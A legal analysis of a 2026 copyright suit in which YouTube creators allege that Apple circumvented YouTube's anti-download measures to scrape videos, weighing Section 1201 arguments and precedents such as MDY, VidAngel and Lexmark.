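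The claim that the video and the file are one work depends on copyright law's distinction between a work and its copies. A novel is one work, and each printed paperback is a copy of it. Section 1201(a) protects access to a "work", so Apple argues that the creators cannot treat the file as something separate that the public has not yet accessed. The creators had themselves written that the files are not distinct from the works. Ted Entertainment replies that this statement was meant to stop Apple from arguing that it took mere files rather than copyrighted works. The creators add that one work can exist in several copies, and that its owner can set different conditions of access for each.

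The complaint gives Apple some support for describing the measures as limits on downloading. The creators wrote that YouTube introduced them "to impede the downloading of audiovisual content", and they list scraping and bulk extraction among the things YouTube prohibits. Apple's lawyers point out that nobody can download or mine a video without first reaching it. They cite *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), in which the Ninth Circuit treated unauthorized downloading as a matter of the copyright owner's reproduction right. Under section 1201(a)(3)(B), however, whether a measure controls access depends on what it requires when it operates, not on why YouTube installed it, so the cipher could be an access control even if YouTube built it to stop downloads.

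### The opaque box and the glass box

Apple illustrates the two provisions with a painting. If the owner locks it in a box that is black on every side, nobody can see, photograph or otherwise use it until someone opens the box. If a museum displays it in a glass box, visitors can look at it but cannot photocopy it. Apple says that section 1201(a) covers the black box and section 1201(b) covers the glass box, and that an access control must therefore block every use of a work. It adds that blackening one side of a glass box does not make it a black box, because people can still see in through the other sides.

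The creators object that neither the statute nor any court has adopted this comparison. They also say it favors them, because nobody can stream a video until YouTube's player has solved the rolling cipher and supplied a valid token.

The glass box comparison explains the difference between access and use well, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Anyone who walks past a glass box can see inside, whereas the creators allege that YouTube's servers send nothing until the requesting software passes several checks. A person using YouTube's player can simply watch the video, but any other program is shut out until it imitates the player. Much of the disagreement is about whether "access" means what a person can see or what a piece of software can fetch.

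### What the creators mean by access

The creators accept that they let the public watch their videos, but say they permitted only streaming through YouTube's player. They note that Congress wrote "access" rather than "view" or "watch", and they quote Merriam-Webster's definition, "freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something". In 2022, a federal court in Connecticut relied on the same definition in a case about Yout, a service for saving YouTube videos. If access includes obtaining, the public can watch a video without having access to the file.

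The dictionary definition is too broad, though. If access also includes the ability to "make use of" a work, every restriction on use becomes a restriction on access, and section 1201(b) no longer covers anything separate. The creators need only the narrower sense of obtaining the work, and they have better support for that in the House committee's 1998 report, which compared circumvention to "breaking into a locked room in order to obtain a copy of a book". Apple quotes this line to show that circumvention takes some force, but the line also describes breaking in to obtain a copy, not just to read the book.

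The creators also say that Apple would have violated section 1201(a) even if it had solved the cipher and then only streamed the videos in its own software, without advertisements and without saving anything. Apple would have made no lasting copy, but it would still have had to get past the cipher. If the cipher works as they describe, it does more than prevent copying.

The creators argue that the measures can control access even if they also restrict copying. They cite a 2017 report in which the Copyright Office uses the term "merged access and copy controls". Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* likewise says that the distinction is not always clear-cut and that many measures do both.

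Apple accepts that one measure can control both access and copying, but says it must first keep people from the work, for example by encrypting it, and then also limit what they do once they have access. As an example of a measure that controls only copying, Apple cites the same Copyright Office report's description of technology that stops people from copying an e-book after they have downloaded it. The creators allege that YouTube viewers, unlike that e-book's reader, never have the file on their devices.

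### What Congress was told, and what its committees wrote

Apple's best historical evidence is Marybeth Peters's 1997 testimony to the House subcommittee that the measures covered by section 1201(b) "might include a technology that blocks users from downloading copies". The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit gave an even closer example in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, when it described streaming that lets people watch a work but prevents them from downloading a permanent copy. The creators answer neither passage in their August brief.

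Neither passage decides the case, because Peters was a witness giving an example and the Sixth Circuit's rulings do not bind a judge in California. Both passages also describe a technology that only blocks downloads, whereas the creators say YouTube's measures also block unauthorized streaming. Still, the technology described is very close to YouTube's, and the passages suggest that people who thought carefully about the statute in its early years would have applied section 1201(b) to a streaming site's download block.

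Part of what Peters said helps the creators. Apple quotes her as telling the subcommittee that a copyright owner may publish a work while controlling the conditions under which others see it, such as by charging a fee or restricting how they use it. On this view, an owner who publishes a work on limited terms still controls access to it. A creator who makes a video available only in YouTube's player has arguably done this.

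The House committee wrote that the ban on circumvention "does not apply to the subsequent actions of a person" who has already obtained authorized access to a copy of a work, even if that person then gets around additional protections. Apple reads this as describing its own situation. But the committee referred to access to a copy, which the Copyright Act defines as a material object in which a work is fixed. Someone who buys a book or a disc has a copy, but a person watching YouTube receives temporary segments, and it is doubtful that these amount to authorized access to a copy as the committee meant it.

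The Senate Judiciary Committee described two pure cases. A measure that stops people from copying a work but does nothing to prevent access to its "plain text" falls only under section 1201(b). A measure that limits the plain text to authorized people but does nothing more to prevent copying falls only under section 1201(a). The creators' description of YouTube matches neither case. In their account, the player must pass checks before anyone sees the plain text, everyone can get the player free, and the same checks also hinder copying.

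Apple also cites a comparison from *Nimmer on Copyright*, which it calls the leading treatise in the field. The treatise says section 1201(a) is about breaking into a digital house, and section 1201(b) is about violating the "house rules" once inside. The comparison fits a guest who enters with permission and then copies what is there, but the parties dispute whether a YouTube viewer is inside the house. Apple says that watching a video puts the viewer inside. On the creators' theory, the viewer is still outside and sees only what YouTube chooses to show.

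### *MDY v. Blizzard*

Both sides rely on the Ninth Circuit's decision in a dispute over the online game *World of Warcraft*. Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a program that plays the game's early levels automatically, and sold it through his company, MDY. Blizzard, which makes the game, introduced software called Warden to detect such programs and keep them off its servers, and Donnelly altered Glider to escape detection. The trial court held MDY liable for copyright infringement and for dealing in a circumvention tool.

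In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the court reversed the finding of copyright infringement. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that players who used MDY's program Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not violate its exclusive rights under copyright, because Glider neither altered nor copied the game's software. The court still upheld MDY's liability under section 1201(a)(2), which bans dealing in tools that defeat access controls, even though nobody had infringed a copyright.

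Callahan reached that result by comparing the wording of the two provisions:

- Section 1201(a) protects a "work", while section 1201(b) protects "a right of a copyright owner", such as the right to reproduce the work.
- Only section 1201(a) names descrambling and decrypting as forms of circumvention, and someone can do either just to watch or listen, without copying anything.
- Only section 1201(a) bans the act itself.
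- Only section 1201(a) comes with a procedure for granting exemptions, which Callahan took as a sign that Congress was balancing a new right against the public's interest in access.

She concluded that the two provisions create different rights, and that this reading leaves neither one superfluous. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit had required a connection between the circumvention and infringement. The creators can sue Apple for circumvention alone only because the Ninth Circuit declined to add that requirement.

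Apple can use two parts of the decision. Callahan described descrambling as enabling a person "to watch or listen to a work without authorization", which suggests that she thought of access mainly as seeing and hearing. Apple also invokes her concern about making either provision superfluous. It argues that if a block on downloading counts as an access control because it keeps people from the file, section 1201(a) will absorb section 1201(b).

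That last argument reads too much into *MDY*. In the same passage, Callahan wrote that a single measure could both control access and protect against infringement, and that a company selling a tool to defeat it could be liable under both provisions. Under the creators' theory, Section 1201(b) would also still cover measures that Section 1201(a) does not, such as disabled printing or a block on copying an e-book that the reader has already downloaded.

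Apple's argument about consequences is better. Congress chose not to ban the act of defeating a copy control, but under the creators' theory that choice would have very little effect on streaming. Most streaming services check the player before sending a video, so almost any technical block on saving one could qualify as an access control. A teacher who saves ten seconds of a public video to discuss in class might then violate section 1201(a), even if showing the clip is fair use. Duke Law gives a similar example in which DVD encryption can stop a person from taking a short clip for a class presentation.

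*MDY* does not settle whether that result is acceptable. The case involved no streaming, nobody wanted to save a file, and the game's servers were open only to subscribers, so Callahan had no reason to consider a work that the public can watch for free but may not save.

### *Disney v. VidAngel*

The creators rely most on the VidAngel case, which involved discs that people had bought and were entitled to play. VidAngel ran a streaming service that removed sex, violence and bad language from films. It bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs, used a program called AnyDVD HD to decrypt one disc of each title, and stored the film on its servers. Customers paid $20 for a disc that nearly always stayed in VidAngel's vault, watched the filtered film online, and usually sold the disc back within hours for a dollar or two less.

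Disney and three other studios sued VidAngel for copyright infringement and circumvention. The trial judge, André Birotte, who later let the creators' suit against Snap proceed in 2026, ordered VidAngel to stop while the case went on. VidAngel appealed, and Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, upheld the order in *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (2017).

VidAngel first argued that everyone who buys a disc has the studios' permission to decrypt it to watch the film. Hurwitz replied that the law excuses people the owner has authorized to circumvent the measure, not everyone the owner has authorized to see the work. Buyers had permission to watch only on a player that the studios' licensors had approved. This answer weakens Apple's reliance on YouTube's terms of service, which do not give users permission to get around the site's checks.

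VidAngel's other argument was almost the same as Apple's. The studios let buyers decrypt a disc to watch it and objected only to decryption for copying, so VidAngel argued that the encryption controlled use, not access. Hurwitz rejected this because nothing in the statute prevents one measure from controlling both. VidAngel then compared itself to someone who is given the key to a locked room and enters only to photograph the contents. Hurwitz answered that nobody had given VidAngel a key, since only authorized players receive one.

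The decision also makes it hard to accept that access to a work in one form is access to it in every form. The studios sold the same films through cinemas, downloads, cable television and subscription services. If watching a film anywhere gave a person access to the "work" for every purpose, the disc's encryption would not control access for anyone who had seen the film on television. Hurwitz considered only whether VidAngel had permission to decrypt the discs. Apple can reply that people had to pay for most of the other ways to watch the films, while YouTube shows the creators' videos free to everyone, but section 1201(a) does not mention price.

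*VidAngel* has limits that the creators' brief does not mention. Hurwitz was reviewing a preliminary order, so he had to decide only whether Birotte had acted within his discretion in finding that the studios were likely to win. VidAngel had conceded that the encryption was an access control and raised the use-control argument for the first time on appeal. Hurwitz doubted that it could still make the argument, but he also rejected it. The later proceedings did not really test the argument either. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc. v. VidAngel Inc* (2019) reports that the trial court found VidAngel's liability undisputed in 2019 because the company had admitted circumventing the encryption.

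Hurwitz's reasoning also has a weak spot. He cited the same page of the House report that Apple quotes to show that an authorized way of watching does not excuse circumvention. He read the page as presuming that a defendant might have authorized access to a copy before circumventing anything. But according to Apple's quotation, the committee was explaining that the ban does not apply to such a person. VidAngel owned its discs, so the passage, read literally, seems to favor it, a problem Hurwitz did not discuss. Apple could raise this with the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court, but Seeborg has to follow the decision either way.

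Under *VidAngel*, then, a trial judge in California can't conclude that a measure is a copy control just because the public has a lawful way to watch. The decision is much less helpful for determining whether a disputed measure controls access.

### *Hattler v. Ashton* and the older rulings

Apple's closest authority on the wording is *Hattler v. Ashton*, decided by a federal court in Los Angeles in April 2017. The court read section 1201(a)(1) narrowly, to exclude "technologies that permit access to copyrighted work, but restrict copying". It dismissed the claim because nobody disputed that the public could see the works, and it refused to let the plaintiff try again. If Seeborg had adopted that reasoning, Apple would probably have won.

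The decision is weaker than the quotation suggests. It is unpublished, other trial judges do not have to follow it, and it came four months before *VidAngel*. Ted Entertainment obtained the complaint from Hattler's case and reports that he accused the defendants of circumventing "the technological measures" on his sites without saying what they were. The court therefore had no specific measure, such as a cipher or token, to examine. A judge could agree that Hattler's claim was too vague without accepting that no publicly visible work can have an access control.

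Apple cites several other rulings, with mixed success. In *Coupons v. Stottlemire* (2008), a judge in Seeborg's district enforced the distinction at this same early stage, dismissing a claim that blurred the line between the two provisions. In a 2012 case against the University of California, another court found no violation of section 1201(a) when someone copied DVDs they had lawful access to. The creators say this reasoning no longer holds after *VidAngel*, and they seem to be right, because VidAngel also had lawful access to its discs.

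In *Lasica v. America Online* (2015), a case about a photograph on the sharing site Flickr, the court wrote that a person with lawful access to a work does not violate section 1201 by using it in a prohibited way. But the order was tentative and concerned a section 1201(b) claim, and the photographer had alleged only a license that barred commercial use, with no technical barrier to the picture. The case would help Apple against a claim based on YouTube's terms alone, but the creators' claim does not rest only on those terms.

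Apple also quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping a public website is not "analogous to breaking and entering". The court was interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. In *VidAngel*, Hurwitz had already declined to apply two decisions under that statute because they concerned different wording.

### How far the DVD comparison goes

*VidAngel* binds Seeborg, so whether YouTube's measures control access depends a good deal on how much a YouTube video resembles a DVD. The table compares the discs in that case with YouTube as the creators describe it.

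| | DVD | YouTube video |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure encrypts | The film itself | The file's address or a signature, not the file |
| Where the key is | In players from licensed manufacturers | In player software that YouTube sends to every browser |
| What a lawful viewer holds | A complete but encrypted copy | Short segments that the player discards |
| What a lawful viewer may do | Play the film, but not copy it | Stream the video, but not download it |

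Apple distinguishes YouTube videos from DVDs by what is encrypted. A DVD's contents are encrypted, so a person who has the disc can't watch it until a player decrypts it. Apple says that a YouTube file is readable as soon as someone reaches it, and that the cipher hides only how to reach it. The creators respond by comparing the cipher to a lock on a door.

The creators have the stronger legal argument here. The Senate committee gave a password as its example of an access control, and a password can protect a page of unencrypted text. The definition doesn't require encryption either, since a converted signature or a valid token could count as the "information" in it. Apple also treats passwords as access controls, so it can't consistently argue that the work itself must be encrypted.

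Apple still has a good argument if YouTube's servers will send a file to anyone who has its address, because the cipher would then hide the address without controlling access to the file. However, the creators allege in their amended complaint that no file is "available at a static, unsigned, publicly accessible location". Apple cites the same paragraph for the opposite claim, but at this stage the creators' version prevails unless they contradict it elsewhere.

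The difference in how the keys are distributed is a bigger problem for the creators. Disc makers license their keys to manufacturers under contracts with security requirements, while YouTube sends its unscrambling routine free to anyone who opens a page. That makes it harder to argue that YouTube's scrambling controls access. But people who bought DVD players did not receive the keys themselves. The player used the keys to play a film without letting its owner copy it. YouTube does much the same with software, and *MDY* does not require the measure to be strong.

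The difference in what viewers hold favors the creators. VidAngel already owned a disc containing the whole film, though the disc was encrypted. A YouTube viewer starts with no copy and, according to the creators, never has the whole file. In that respect, YouTube withholds more from its viewers than the studios did.

The statute's history favors Apple. Hurwitz noted that DVD encryption existed when Congress passed the statute, and he quoted the Library of Congress's suggestion in 2000 that the drafters may well have expected it to count as an access control. In the same document, the Library warned that measures that merge access and use controls "arguably would undermine Congress's decision" to treat access and use differently. There is no similar sign that Congress expected a check on streaming software to count as an access control, and Peters gave a download block as an example of a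 measure that controls copying rather than access.

No court has yet decided how much these differences matter. In the record companies' suit, Uncharted Labs argued that YouTube's cipher works differently from DVD encryption, and the court let it raise the point again once there was evidence, according to Loeb & Loeb.

The comparison with DVDs works best for the rolling cipher, the proof-of-origin tokens and the short-lived addresses, which the creators present as conditions of seeing any video. It fits IP blocking and CAPTCHAs less well, because a user has often watched several videos before either appears. The creators wrote that YouTube makes "continued access" depend on proper behavior, and Apple treats this as an admission that users get access before the rules on behavior apply. In *MDY*, Callahan accepted that an access control can also revoke access that a user already has, which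 weakens Apple's reading. In July 2026, a federal court in New York let Reddit pursue a claim that bot detection on Google's search pages controls access, even though human users can see the same content, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains.

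## Whether viewers must pass the measures, and whether scraping circumvents them

Even if YouTube's measures control access, Apple has two more arguments, either of which would defeat the claim. The first is that the measures require nothing of an ordinary viewer, so they do not "effectively" control access as the statute defines the term. The second is that nothing Apple allegedly did to the measures counts as circumvention.

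### "In the ordinary course of its operation"

Under section 1201(a)(3)(B), a measure must, "in the ordinary course of its operation", require someone to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access. Apple reads those words to mean that every user must encounter the measure before seeing the work and then do something to get past it, such as type a password. Apple's lawyers describe a gate that must be the only way in, start closed, and stop everyone. They compare YouTube's bot detection to a lens that darkens in some conditions but may stay clear forever.

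None of the five measures meets both conditions. The rolling cipher, the proof-of-origin tokens and the short-lived addresses apply to every viewing, but the player handles them without any action by the viewer. A CAPTCHA makes the user do something, but most viewers never see one. IP blocking meets neither condition, because most people never trigger a block and they avoid one just by not sending too many requests. Apple wins on this point only if both conditions are required. If only one were required, at least one measure would meet it, and the creators say that one measure is enough.

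The wording only partly supports Apple. "Its" refers to the measure, so the phrase describes how the measure normally works, not how viewers normally behave. A CAPTCHA is working normally when it blocks a suspicious request until the challenge is answered. Apple quotes Marybeth Peters's 1997 testimony that the phrase would exclude technologies that control access by accident or "only when used in an unusual way". But Peters was describing unusual uses of a technology, and CAPTCHAs are usually used to test suspected bots.

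Ted Entertainment makes a similar point by comparing the measures to a burglar alarm, which operates in the ordinary course even when it stays silent for the homeowner. The comparison answers Apple's complaint that some measures are usually inactive, but it does not show that they control access, because an alarm that only rings does not keep anyone out.

Apple's own example of a true access control undermines the idea that the viewer must personally do something. Apple cites *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), in which a New York court explained that nobody can reach the film on a protected DVD without three keys. The DVD player supplies those keys, while the viewer only inserts the disc, presses play and probably knows nothing about encryption. If a DVD player can apply the required process on the viewer's behalf, it is hard to see why YouTube's player cannot. Apple's objection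 that YouTube encrypts only an address concerns what the measure protects, not who performs the process.

Judge Birotte took the creators' view in the Snap case. According to Ted Entertainment's brief, he wrote that an access control need not be "a paywall, password prompt, or other measure requiring affirmative user input". The creators allege in the amended complaint that the cipher operates "for every playback of every video by every requestor". If that is true, the cipher meets Apple's first condition, and the only one left for the creators to overcome is that the viewer must act consciously.

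### What the Ninth Circuit decided about Warden

The Ninth Circuit applied the same definition to hidden software in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the case about the program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Warden, Blizzard's detection software, had two parts, neither of which required the player to type anything. One scanned the memory of a player's computer for bots before the computer could connect to the game's servers. The other ran from time to time during play, checked for patterns of code associated with known cheats, and removed the player from the game if it found any.

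Judge Callahan concluded that Warden did not control access to the game's individual images and sounds, because a player could reach them without signing on. She found that it did control access to the live game, which was open only to players connected to Blizzard's servers. To argue that YouTube's measures fail, Apple quotes her statement that "a player need not encounter Warden" to reach certain works. Its lawyers replace her description of those works with "the works at issue" and leave out her conclusion about the live game.

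As the creators describe it, a YouTube video is much more like the live game than like the game's images and sounds, which were already on the player's own computer. The video stays on YouTube's servers until the requesting software passes the checks. Apple argues that the cases differ because Callahan was dealing with distinct elements of a game, whereas a video and its file are one work. This distinction helps Apple only if people can reach that work somewhere without passing the checks, and the creators say they can't.

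*MDY* also contradicts Apple's claim that an access control must block access from the start. The second part of Warden acted on people who were already playing, and Callahan wrote that an access control can "revoke access if a secondary check determines that access was unauthorized". That supports treating IP blocks and CAPTCHAs as access controls. But she was describing a measure that, like Warden, also blocks people at the start, so she did not have to decide whether a measure that only removes them later would qualify. The creators try to address this by alleging that YouTube checks the IP address at the start of every request, before sending any content.

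Apple also quotes the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright* for the view that the statute does not protect technologies "designed to discriminate between categories of users". Read broadly, this view cannot be right in the Ninth Circuit, because Warden discriminated between people and bots, and a password discriminates between those who have it and everyone else.

### *Lexmark* and the unlocked door

Lexmark's printers exchanged an authentication code with a chip on Lexmark's toner cartridges, and Static Control sold chips that let other companies' cartridges pass the check. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the program that ran the printer. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), because anyone who bought a printer could read the program from its memory without going through the exchange.

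The *Lexmark* court compared this to a house with a lock on one door and none on the other. In the passage Apple quotes, it said the statute does not naturally cover a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open". Callahan quoted *Lexmark* on this point in *MDY*, so it carries more weight in San Francisco than an out-of-circuit decision usually would.

Apple says that YouTube leaves access open in two ways: anyone can watch a video on its public page, and anyone can fetch the file from the address where YouTube stores it. The public page is a poor match for *Lexmark*, because everyone can watch there but only with software that passes the checks. A measure that is easy to pass can still control access, since Callahan required only "some degree of control".

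The file address could be much more damaging to the creators' case. If YouTube's servers send a file to anyone who requests it from a fixed address, the cipher is like Lexmark's authentication exchange, and the claim based on it probably fails. Apple also cites *Digital Drilling v. Petrolink* (2020), in which the Fifth Circuit found no access control partly because the data sat in an "open database file". Ted Entertainment replies that YouTube's files are not open in this way, because every request must carry current, signed parameters.

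The IP-blocking case with the closest facts is *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), from a federal court in Indiana. CouponCabin found its material on competing websites and hired a security company to block traffic from the service providers that scrapers used most. The defendants switched to providers that were not blocked. The court dismissed the claim because the site remained accessible to everyone else.

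Ted Entertainment says the court dismissed the case because that measure was plainly ineffective, and that it did not hold that an IP block can never control access. This is a fair reading, but almost every IP block has the same weakness, since a user can return from an address the site has not blocked. The creators' better answer is that the decision does not bind Seeborg and that *MDY*, which does, sets a low standard.

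The U.S. District Court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) in a suit against OpenAI helps Apple less. It concerned robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, but which does not block them.

### The Copyright Office's 2024 report

Apple's best authority on IP blocking comes from the 2024 round of exemptions to the circumvention ban. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, considered seven groups of proposals for new or broader exemptions. The fourth was for good-faith research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. It concerned access to computer programs and did not seek permission to download videos.

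The relevant passage covers rate limits and similar restrictions on users of generative AI systems. According to Apple, the Office concluded that such restrictions "do not effectively control access to a work". The Office reasoned that they require a user only to refrain from certain conduct, not to apply information, a process or a treatment. It also doubted that the researchers' ways of evading them would count as circumvention. Perlmutter recommended denying the exemption, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

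The distinction between applying something and refraining from something is sound and fits YouTube's rate limits closely. A viewer who stays below the threshold has not supplied a code or performed a process. The creators can argue that every request includes an IP address, which is information, and that YouTube checks it. But viewers supply the address because any server on the internet needs it to send a reply, not because YouTube checks it.

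The same reasoning doesn't work for a CAPTCHA, which requires an answer. Apple applies it to CAPTCHAs anyway by grouping them with IP blocking under its own label, "Automation Detectors". In one quotation from the Office's report, Apple's lawyers replace the Office's description of the restrictions with that label in brackets.

Ted Entertainment responds that the Office had very little evidence. Its brief quotes the Office's statement that rotating IP addresses, "based on the thin record before the Office", did not appear to involve circumventing an effective control. The caution is reasonable, since people seeking an exemption must supply the evidence for it, and Perlmutter wrote that a denial is not a judgment on the merits of the activity. The report also doesn't bind Seeborg. But a thin record is a better explanation for uncertainty about how a particular system works than for the Office's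 reading of the statute, which more evidence wouldn't change.

Several courts have treated CAPTCHAs as access controls. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007), a federal court in Los Angeles reasoned that a CAPTCHA requires a user to apply information to gain access, which is almost the exact wording of the definition. The same court took that view again in *Ticketmaster v. Prestige Entertainment* (2018), and a court in Seeborg's district took it in *Craigslist v. Naturemarket* (2010).

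The two readings give these results:

| Measure | On Apple's reading | On the creators' reading | Main weakness in the creators' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Fails: the viewer does nothing | Qualifies: the player converts a signature for every viewing | The server may release files without it |
| Proof-of-origin token | Fails: the viewer does nothing | Qualifies: the player must supply a valid code | YouTube may only degrade some requests that lack one |
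| Short-lived address | Fails: the viewer does nothing | Qualifies: each request needs a current, signed link | A permanent address may work as well |
| Blocking and rate limits | Fails: most viewers never trigger them | Qualifies: YouTube checks every request and can revoke access | Viewers only have to refrain from excessive use |
| CAPTCHA | Fails: most viewers never see one | Qualifies: whoever sees one must answer it | It may appear only after someone has watched several videos |

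The creators' reading is closer to the statute's words and to *MDY*, so the three checks on every viewing should pass this test if they work as alleged. A CAPTCHA also has a good chance of passing, because it literally requires users to supply information, but it is doubtful that IP blocking would pass.

### What counts as circumvention

Apple's third argument concerns the verbs that define circumvention in section 1201(a)(3)(A). Apple relies on the principle that "a word is known by the company it keeps" to argue that "avoid" and "bypass" must mean something like descrambling or decrypting, the two examples that come first. Under this reading, a person has to act against the measure, and neither ignoring it nor complying with it is enough.

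Apple also points out that the definition in section 1201(b) leaves out those two examples. Courts presume that Congress had a reason for such differences, and Apple infers that the examples make section 1201(a) narrower.

The comparison can also be used against Apple. In section 1201(b), the phrase "avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating, or otherwise impairing" suggests that each of these acts is a way of impairing the measure. In section 1201(a), "otherwise" comes before "avoid", so a person can apparently avoid a measure without impairing it. And if "avoid" covered only acts that disable a measure, as Apple reads it, the word would add almost nothing to "deactivate".

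### Borrowed passwords and genuine keys

Apple's position is stronger in the case law, where several courts have refused to treat the misuse of a real credential as circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company got into a competitor's online service with a password the competitor had issued to somebody else. A New York court held that the company had bypassed permission to go through the measure, but not the measure itself. *Nimmer* also distinguishes hacking around a password from using a real one without permission.

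*DISH Network v. World Cable* (2012), also from New York, extended this reasoning to deceit. The defendants had allegedly deceived DISH, a satellite television company, into giving them access to its programs, which they then copied and sold. The court said that lying to get access might break other laws but did not violate the DMCA. In its view, a person who gets access through the normal process, as its designers intended, has not avoided or bypassed anything.

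In *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), another judge in Seeborg's district, Saundra Armstrong, dismissed a claim over the unauthorized distribution of genuine serial keys for Adobe's software. She refused to let Adobe amend the complaint because no new facts could make the claim valid. Apple says that courts that have ruled the other way are a "distinct minority", and cites a Georgia decision that uses the analogy of a thief with a stolen house key, who has no right to enter but uses the lock exactly as its maker intended.

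This rule is useful in practice because it keeps section 1201 from becoming a general law against misusing accounts. Without it, someone who watches a film with a cousin's streaming password might be circumventing an access control.

Ted Entertainment answers that these defendants all used genuine, unaltered credentials. Adobe had generated the serial keys, and I.M.S. had issued the password. The creators say YouTube never gave Apple a token or an unscrambled file address, so Apple's software had to extract or imitate them, which their brief calls "reverse-engineering the lock to forge a key".

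*VidAngel* supports the distinction, because software that decrypted each disc correctly, as a licensed player would, still circumvented the encryption. Apple therefore can't win just by showing that YouTube's servers accepted its requests. It has to show that it was entitled to make them in that way, or that it was using a real credential of the kind in *I.M.S.*

The creators also quote the U.S. District Court's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) in the record companies' suit against Suno, an AI music company. Judge Saylor wrote that whether a user has permission to use the authorized process "is not the subject of" section 1201(a)(1). The creators cite this to show that valid credentials prove nothing by themselves. But on its own, the sentence could equally support Apple, since the court in *I.M.S.* also distinguished lacking permission from circumventing a measure.

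### Programs that pass as people

The Ticketmaster decisions are harder for Apple to explain. RMG sold software that let ticket brokers search for and buy tickets automatically, and the court held that Ticketmaster was likely to win its circumvention claim. A bot that answers a CAPTCHA correctly has complied with the measure in Apple's sense, because it has given the site the information requested and the site has let it in. But it has also defeated the purpose of the test, which is to find out whether a person is there.

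*MDY* provides an even better answer, though the creators do not use it in this part of their brief. After Donnelly altered Glider to evade Warden, a computer running it looked to Blizzard like any other player's computer, and Blizzard's servers let it connect. Apple describes its alleged conduct in much the same way, writing that it presented itself "as any other user would" and that YouTube let it in. Callahan still upheld MDY's liability for dealing in a circumvention tool, and the same definition of circumvention applies to both the ban on tools and the ban on the act of circumventing.

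In the Ninth Circuit, then, hiding from a check meant to distinguish people from programs can be circumvention. *World Cable* and *I.M.S.* come from New York trial courts, which cannot override Ninth Circuit precedent. The decisions could be reconciled, because the defendants in those two cases deceived a company about who they were or used another customer's password, while Glider deceived the technological measure itself. Most of the creators' allegations also involve deceiving a technological measure.

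Two July 2026 rulings about scraping Google's search results support the argument that disguising a scraper can be circumvention. In one, a judge in Seeborg's district suggested that misrepresenting a device or location may be circumvention, though Apple dismisses that remark as unnecessary to the decision. In the other, a New York court accepted allegations about proxies and false software identities, according to Loeb & Loeb.

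### Which addresses Apple had

Apple also argues that it never had to deal with the measures. The creators say Apple had a dataset listing the videos by address, and Apple contends that no one with such a list would have reason to use a descrambling tool to discover those addresses.

But Panda-70M lists page addresses, and the tool finds file addresses, so Apple's lawyers are wrong to write that the dataset provides "the same information" as a descrambling tool. They explain the difference correctly when they describe the rolling cipher, which connects a "page URL" to a "file URL".

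Having a copy of Panda-70M is like having a link to a video from a friend, in that the user's software still has to deal with the cipher. Even a list of file addresses would have been of little use if, as the creators allege, each working link soon expires and is tied to a single session.

No public evidence suggests that Apple had a separate list of file addresses. Apple's fallback argument is that visiting a public location is not circumvention, however the visitor learned where it was. That argument depends on whether YouTube's files are open to anyone who knows the address, which the parties dispute.

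### How the allegations fit each measure

The creators' case is strongest on the rolling cipher. Ted Entertainment overstates the point when it says that using yt-dlp to defeat the cipher is descrambling a scrambled work. The cipher scrambles an address or a signature, not the video, so "bypass" fits better. Apple stresses that the resulting requests were "valid", but they were valid only because the software had reproduced a routine that YouTube meant its own player to perform.

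The claim about tokens depends on facts that nobody outside Apple knows. If Apple's software forged tokens, the cases on genuine passwords and serial keys do not protect Apple. If it reused genuine tokens, Apple has a better but still incomplete argument, because the tokens differ from the password in *I.M.S.* That password identified a customer and worked the same way for whoever typed it. A proof-of-origin token is supposed to identify the software making the request, so it becomes false when different software uses it.

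The creators allege that Apple rotated IP addresses so that it could continue after YouTube had detected and blocked one, and they compare this to returning to a checkpoint "in a fresh disguise". If Apple changed addresses to get past a block that YouTube had already imposed, it avoided the block in the ordinary sense of the word. Apple replies that it did not merely look like an authorized user but "was an authorized user". That is difficult to accept if YouTube had just refused its requests.

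Apple may have spread its downloads over many machines from the beginning, so that no single address ever sent enough requests to trigger a block or a CAPTCHA. YouTube would then never have refused Apple access or asked it to pass a test. The creators can argue that Apple arranged its traffic to avoid these measures, and the statute does use the word "avoid". But everyone who watches YouTube at a normal pace also avoids them. A court would need a way to distinguish Apple from ordinary viewers, and the obvious one is Apple's intention, though the statute's definition of circumvention doesn't mention intention.

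The allegation about short-lived links is the weakest. The creators say that Apple kept obtaining new authorization and generating new links as the old ones expired, but a viewer does much the same by reloading the page. If YouTube issued each new link in response to a proper request, Apple did not circumvent anything by getting one, even if it made requests faster than any person could. The creators need to show that Apple's software obtained the links by posing as YouTube's player, which would make this claim largely the same as the claims about the cipher and the tokens.

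## What the judge decided and what he left open

Seeborg rejected Apple's argument that it did not necessarily circumvent anything because the videos were publicly available. According to Sostav.ru's *Apple предстоит суд с авторами видео на YouTube* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of MediaPost's report, he reasoned that YouTube limits access to videos through its own playback system, and that getting them another way may violate the platform's technical restrictions and terms of use. The summary does not quote the order, name the precedents he relied on, or specify which of YouTube's five measures he found sufficient.

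This reasoning, as reported, is close to the creators' main answer on access, that they let the public watch their videos only in YouTube's player. It gives less indication of how the judge viewed Apple's other two arguments, on the ordinary course and on circumvention. The terms of use alone could not have supported the claim, because breaking a contract term is not circumvention.

### What the result implies

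Any one of Apple's three arguments would have ended the case, so Seeborg must have found all three insufficient at this stage for at least one measure.

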